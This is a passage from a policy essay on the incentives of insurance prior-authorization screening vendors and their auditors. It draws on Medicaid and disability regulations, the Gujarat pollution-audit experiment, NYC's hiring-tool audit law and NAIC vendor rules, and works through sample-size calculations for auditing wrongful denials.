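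The other rule does cover the choice of reviewers. For disability benefits from employers' plans, a reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal must not depend on "the likelihood that the individual will support the denial of benefits", according to eCFR. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal claims and appeals and external review processes* (2020) contains a matching rule for most health plans.

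Under the disability rule, as the US Labor Department explained in the Federal Register (2016), a plan may not pay bonuses based on a reviewer's number of denials or hire a medical expert because of the expert's reputation for outcomes in disputed cases. If an outside company hires the reviewers, the plan must use its contract and continued monitoring to make sure the company follows the same principle. The department declined to add numerical limits, such as one commenter's proposal that medical consultants certify that they earn no more than 20 percent of their income from reviewing files for insurers and benefit plans.

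The two rules still leave a gap. The Medicaid rule covers companies but restricts only their pay. The claims rule restricts hiring, but it refers to "any individual" and gives claims adjudicators and medical experts as examples. An insurer that picked a doctor for being strict would break the claims rule, but one that picked vendor B for its strict model could argue that neither a company nor a model is an individual. A regulator might answer that the same regulations require plans to design the whole claims process to be impartial, but that duty is less specific.

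### Little sign of enforcement

There is little public evidence that regulators enforce the Medicaid pay rule, and their wider oversight of denials has been weak. In 2019, Medicaid plans refused one in eight requests for prior authorization, and 12 of 115 plans refused more than a quarter, according to HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans*. Most states did not routinely check whether a sample of the denials was appropriate. Federal rules did not require states to monitor denials, and most states offered no outside medical review, according to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*.

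States must hire outside organisations to review their Medicaid plans, but MACPAC notes that these organisations don't have to assess whether denials were clinically right. Since 2026, plans have had to publish their overall denial rates and the share of requests they approve on appeal, but these figures don't show how a plan pays its vendors.

Counting reported penalties wouldn't show how often states act, because the reports can be incomplete. According to the Becker's article *Medicaid managed care is dominating*, one state reported a $2,500 sanction but left out $33.8 million in damages it had charged under its contracts. Those damages may have been unrelated to reviewers' pay.

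Some plans publicly declare that they comply. In its *Incentives Statement*, Oklahoma Complete Health says it does not reward reviewers, including those at outside companies, for issuing denials. That may well be true, and although patients can't check it, a state could do so fairly easily by asking for the vendor's contract and fee schedule, since this doesn't require a doctor to read medical records.

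### What public buyers ask for

State Medicaid agencies are well placed to demand better terms because they hire the insurers that hire the vendors. Smithey and Melo reviewed some of these agencies' contracts and say the strategies they found can apply to vendors as well as insurers. Pennsylvania requires a denial notice to explain which clinical facts the insurer considered and why the patient did not qualify. Michigan bars insurers from requiring prior authorization for necessary pregnancy care, which takes those decisions away from vendors. States can also penalize an insurer financially or order it to correct a problem. Smithey and Melo caution that more research is needed to learn which of these methods work best.

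State laws can supply terms that buyers fail to negotiate. By December 2025, seven states had laws on automation in prior authorization. California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas required companies that review care to make their tools available for audit on request, according to MACPAC. But no one MACPAC interviewed described a formal state system for monitoring automation in Medicaid prior authorization, and some states said they lacked the time and resources to develop one.

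MACPAC recommended in June 2026 that states amend their contracts so that Medicaid plans must disclose how they use automation, including how they test and oversee it. It also wants federal officials to make clear that a qualified person must review every refusal based on medical need. These changes would help a state find out which tools its plans use, but they would not set rules for how plans choose vendors. A plan that disclosed everything could still renew B because of its savings.

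### Clients that profit from wrongful denials

The main objection to all these terms is that the client has to want them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, vᵤ is what careful review is worth to the client. A client that cares about careful review is led to a flat fee. But if an insurer loses nothing when a patient wrongly goes without treatment, vᵤ is zero, and its best bonus is the full value of the savings.

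The objection applies less to clients that lose money from the errors, such as lenders that keep their loans and employers that struggle to fill jobs. Even an insurer may want better terms if it fears lawsuits or complaints from the employers that buy its plans. These clients may lack information or bargaining power, and standard contract terms could help with both.

A state Medicaid agency has less reason to tolerate wrongful denials than the insurers it hires, because it pays them a fixed amount per member and doesn't immediately save money when they refuse a treatment. But Smithey and Melo warn that budget pressure, made worse by a 2025 federal law, may hold down those payments and give insurers more reason to deny care.

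If an insurer keeps the savings, fines or damages would have to add the missing $900 to its expected cost for each wrongful denial. If only one in 200 wrongly refused patients won damages, the awards would have to average $180,000. A regulator that detected 5 percent of wrongful denials would have to fine the insurer $18,000 for each one it detected. By comparison, Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000, or about $200 for each violation the state found. Those violations weren't necessarily wrongful denials, and the fine was against the vendor rather than the insurers that had hired it.

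Lawmakers could also extend the hiring rule from individuals to companies and models, so that an insurer could not choose a vendor because it was likely to support denials. An insurer could still hire B and say it preferred B's software. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need the bid scores, the vendors' sales material and any messages from the insurer's staff about denial rates.

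## Audits, and who chooses the auditor

Fines and contract penalties for wrongful denials work only if someone finds the errors. An outside auditor could look for them, but the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors face the same pressure as vendors. Suppose three auditors review the same sample of vendor B's decisions but judge the doubtful cases differently, and report wrongful denial rates of 7, 5 and 3 percent. If B knows the auditors' habits, it will hire the one who reports 3 percent. This is sorting, and it can happen even if all three are honest. If the strictest auditor loses work and starts giving vendors the benefit of the doubt, pool shift occurs as well.

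### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

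The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
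4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants that had stayed in the old system. These show how much the auditors had been hiding:

| | Old system | New system |
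|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

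About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the influence of the most extreme readings is limited.

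The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they exposed a plant to a serious penalty. An audit that found 70 wrongful denials would also do little if no client or regulator acted on it.

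Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because the plants got all three together. Pay for accuracy began a year later, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the new pay began. This suggests that auditors became more accurate, but only if nothing else changed at that moment for just one of the groups.

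The evidence for repeat checks is weaker. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of the plants they audited had received a surprise check, perhaps because they realised more checks might follow.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would still choose them. With higher fees alone, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for a real audit. A regulator that copied only the cheapest change should not expect an 80 percent reduction. Even the full package might work less well after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

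### Reviewers who hear insurance appeals

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. US health insurance appeals come close to an exception. After an insurer rejects an appeal, the patient can often ask an independent review organisation to decide whether to uphold or overturn the decision, as CMS's *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage* explains.

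Under a federal version of this process, a health plan must contract with at least three review organisations and rotate cases among them or choose at random, according to Reinhart's *Health Care Reform*. The organisations can't receive financial incentives based on how likely they are to support a denial.

Rotation stops a plan from picking a reviewer for a particular case, but the plan still picks the three reviewers in the rotation. Suppose five organisations would reverse 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent of the same denials. If cases were assigned at random among all five, the average reversal rate would be 40 percent. If a plan contracted with the three that reverse the fewest denials, the average would be 30 percent, however fairly it rotated the cases. Rewarding reviewers for upholding denials would break the rule on incentives, but it could be difficult to prove why a plan chose those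 three.

Some states do not let the insurer choose the reviewer. Under Iowa's 2026 rules, the insurance commissioner assigns cases by rotation among approved organisations, which must turn down a case if they have a conflict of interest (Iowa Legislature, 2026). A North Dakota law reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires the commissioner to assign cases, at random or by another impartial method. Washington requires insurers to report each assignment within one business day and to send the state information about the final decision (Washington State Legislature). A state with such records could check whether some reviewers almost always side with insurers, although the records, like other appeal figures, cover only the denials that patients challenge.

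### Could a regulator assign AI vendors too?

A regulator could apply the same rule to screening vendors by requiring each insurer to contract with several and divide its requests among them at random. B would then get no extra requests for saving more money, at least until its contract came up for renewal. The vendors would also get similar patients on average, so differences between patients would be unlikely to explain a gap in denial rates.

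But the insurer would have to connect and maintain several systems, and A would get no more work than B despite being more careful. To reward A, the regulator would have to decide which vendors could stay on the list, which would require a measure of wrongful denials. A small employer filling ten jobs could hardly afford several hiring tools.

Assigning auditors would be simpler, because an auditor needs only a sample of case files and has no daily operations to run. A state could charge vendors or their clients a fee, pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's records, which may well be true of medical review. The state could then have a second auditor repeat part of each audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

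### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an auditor has checked them for bias, as the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must renew the audit each year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. They choose the auditor, who can't have a financial stake in the company or the outcome but still depends on employers for work.

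The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday lawsuit. Like the four-fifths rule, it does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer may publish a large disparity and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

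*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data, such as certain time periods, if it discloses this. An employer could therefore shop for an auditor whose methods produce a better ratio.

Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

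Those figures don't mean that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or can override a human's conclusion. Two employers with the same product can have different duties if they give its score different weight. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption.

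Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above four-fifths. The tools may treat groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also have a reason to keep them private. The fine for one continuing violation can reach $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Similarly, Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants avoided filing reports under Gujarat's old audit system.

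In December 2025, the New York State comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where DCWP had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). DCWP had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to an announcement reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that waits for complaints will miss these employers, because their applicants don't know there is anything to complain about.

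DCWP agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still counted the gaps in enforcement among the main developments for employers that use AI. Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more published audits, but employers would still choose the auditors, and the audits would still not count wrongly rejected applicants.

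### An audit that could detect harmful selection

To find out whether a market rewards wrongful denials, an auditor needs to measure how often each vendor makes them. The auditor could draw a random sample of each vendor's denials and approvals, along with requests that doctors withdrew. Independent doctors would then decide each case again from the original file, without knowing the vendor's name, its decision or the model's score. The regulator would publish each vendor's error rates under its name.

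Vendors would also have to log every change to their review thresholds and models, so that the regulator could look for pool shift before bids and renewals. To measure sorting, the regulator would combine the error rates with each vendor's market share over several years and calculate the covariance between wrongful denials and success in winning business. With only six or ten vendors, a positive covariance could easily arise by chance, so the bid scores would still matter.

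The samples don't have to be very large. Vendor A wrongly denies 2 percent of all requests, and B wrongly denies 7 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are these two rates, the number of requests to sample from each vendor is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the risk of finding a difference between two equally good vendors. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between A and B. The result is 266 requests per vendor.

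An auditor can do better by sampling denials separately, because approvals can't be wrongful denials. Of A's 100 denials per 1,000 requests, 20 are wrongful, as are 70 of B's 150. The auditor therefore has to tell 20 percent from 47 percent, which takes far fewer cases:

| Sample | Error rate found, A | Error rate found, B | Cases needed per vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2% | 7% | 266 |
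| Denials only | 20% | 47% | 46 |
| Denials only, if the doctors misjudge 15% of cases | 29% | 48% | 103 |

These figures assume that the samples are random, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the two vendors judge similar patients. The first two rows also assume that the doctors are always right. The formula is only approximate for small samples, so 100 denials would be a safer minimum than 46. Smaller differences take much larger samples to detect, and telling a 2 percent rate from a 3 percent rate would take about 3,800 requests per vendor.

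The auditor also needs a sample of approvals to measure missed waste. About 2 percent of A's approvals are for unneeded treatment, compared with 10 percent for a vendor that never refuses. Detecting that gap takes about 145 approvals from each vendor.

A regulator could also base fines on these samples. If B handles 100,000 requests a year, a 7 percent rate means 7,000 wrongful denials. A fine of $900 for each would remove the gain the insurer that hired B made by choosing it over A, and would total $6.3 million. The regulator would not have to find every wrongful denial or charge $18,000 for each one it found. With 100 denials in the sample, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the insurer could reasonably argue for a lower fine.

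An audit of a hiring tool could follow the same plan. The employer would interview a random sample of rejected applicants together with those who passed, and the interviewers would not know which were which.

### What insurance regulators have done so far

State insurance regulators have mostly collected information. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published by their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, covers 93 health insurers. Of these, 55 percent used components from outside suppliers in their AI systems, and another 15 percent relied entirely on outside products. Only 12 percent said they used AI to deny prior authorization requests, but a company with a threshold like EviCore's could truthfully answer no, because its algorithm only approves requests or sends them to reviewers. The states agreed not to use the answers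 to judge whether any company had obeyed the law.

In December 2025, an NAIC group proposed rules that would have required companies supplying data and models to insurers to register with state insurance departments, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. The draft covered reviews of medical care and claims as well as insurance pricing. In March 2026, the group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting (the decision whether to insure someone), according to NAIC committee papers (2026).

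The July draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is narrower still. It covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies, and registration is voluntary. Registered vendors would report important changes to their models and give regulators test results, change logs and audit trails on request. If a vendor withheld information, a state could stop insurers from using its model. A senior person at the vendor would confirm each year that its controls work, but no independent expert would check a sample of its decisions.

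Extending the change logs to medical review would help regulators see when a vendor like EviCore raised its threshold. The NAIC's current draft doesn't cover companies that screen treatment requests, but the NAIC describes it as the first phase of a broader framework, so a later phase could still extend the logs to them.

Twelve states also piloted a set of questions about insurers' AI systems from March to September 2026, partly during their regular examinations of companies. In September, the NAIC was widening the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. California's insurance department is now asking insurers about their AI, including the role of outside vendors. It will hold a public workshop on December 15, and responses are due by December 30. The department will then consider whether new safeguards are needed (Insurance Journal's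 *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026)).

### Cost, secrecy and disagreement among experts

Having doctors decide cases again is expensive. If two doctors each charge $300 to read a file, an audit of 100 denials and 150 approvals costs $150,000. That is $1.50 per request for a vendor that handles 100,000 requests a year, but $75 per request for one that handles 2,000. Charging every vendor the same amount could drive out small companies and leave clients with fewer choices. A fee based on the number of requests would avoid this, and regulators could audit small vendors less often.

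Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because the doctors need patients' files and the vendor's decisions but not its code or training data. Their audit differs from a contractual right to test the model itself. The threshold log is more sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how a vendor manages its reviews, but a regulator could keep the log confidential and still publish the error rates. The NAIC's draft similarly limits the sharing of confidential information to states that can legally protect it. The audit must also protect patients' privacy, perhaps by removing names and limiting who can see the files.

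Doctors often disagree about what a patient needs, as the heart specialists did in John Cupp's case. The table allows for reviewing doctors' random mistakes, which make the two vendors look more alike and increase the sample needed. In the third row, a 15 percent error rate makes A look worse than it is, but B still looks much worse. Shared bias is harder to correct. If all the doctors favour more treatment than the coverage rules allow, they will overstate wrongful denials, especially for the stricter vendor. The auditor should therefore have doctors apply the written coverage rules and publish how often the doctors disagree.

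Vendors will also try to do well on the audit. In Gujarat, plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An auditor of denials can avoid this problem by choosing cases after the vendor has decided them, so the vendor can't treat them differently. The vendor could still write more persuasive reasons for its refusals, so the doctors reviewing the cases should work from the original file. The vendor could also become stricter about treatments the sample rarely includes, but changing the mix of treatments each year would make that riskier. It could also make requests so tiresome that doctors stop sending them. To detect this, the regulator would have to track how many requests doctors make and find out why they stopped.
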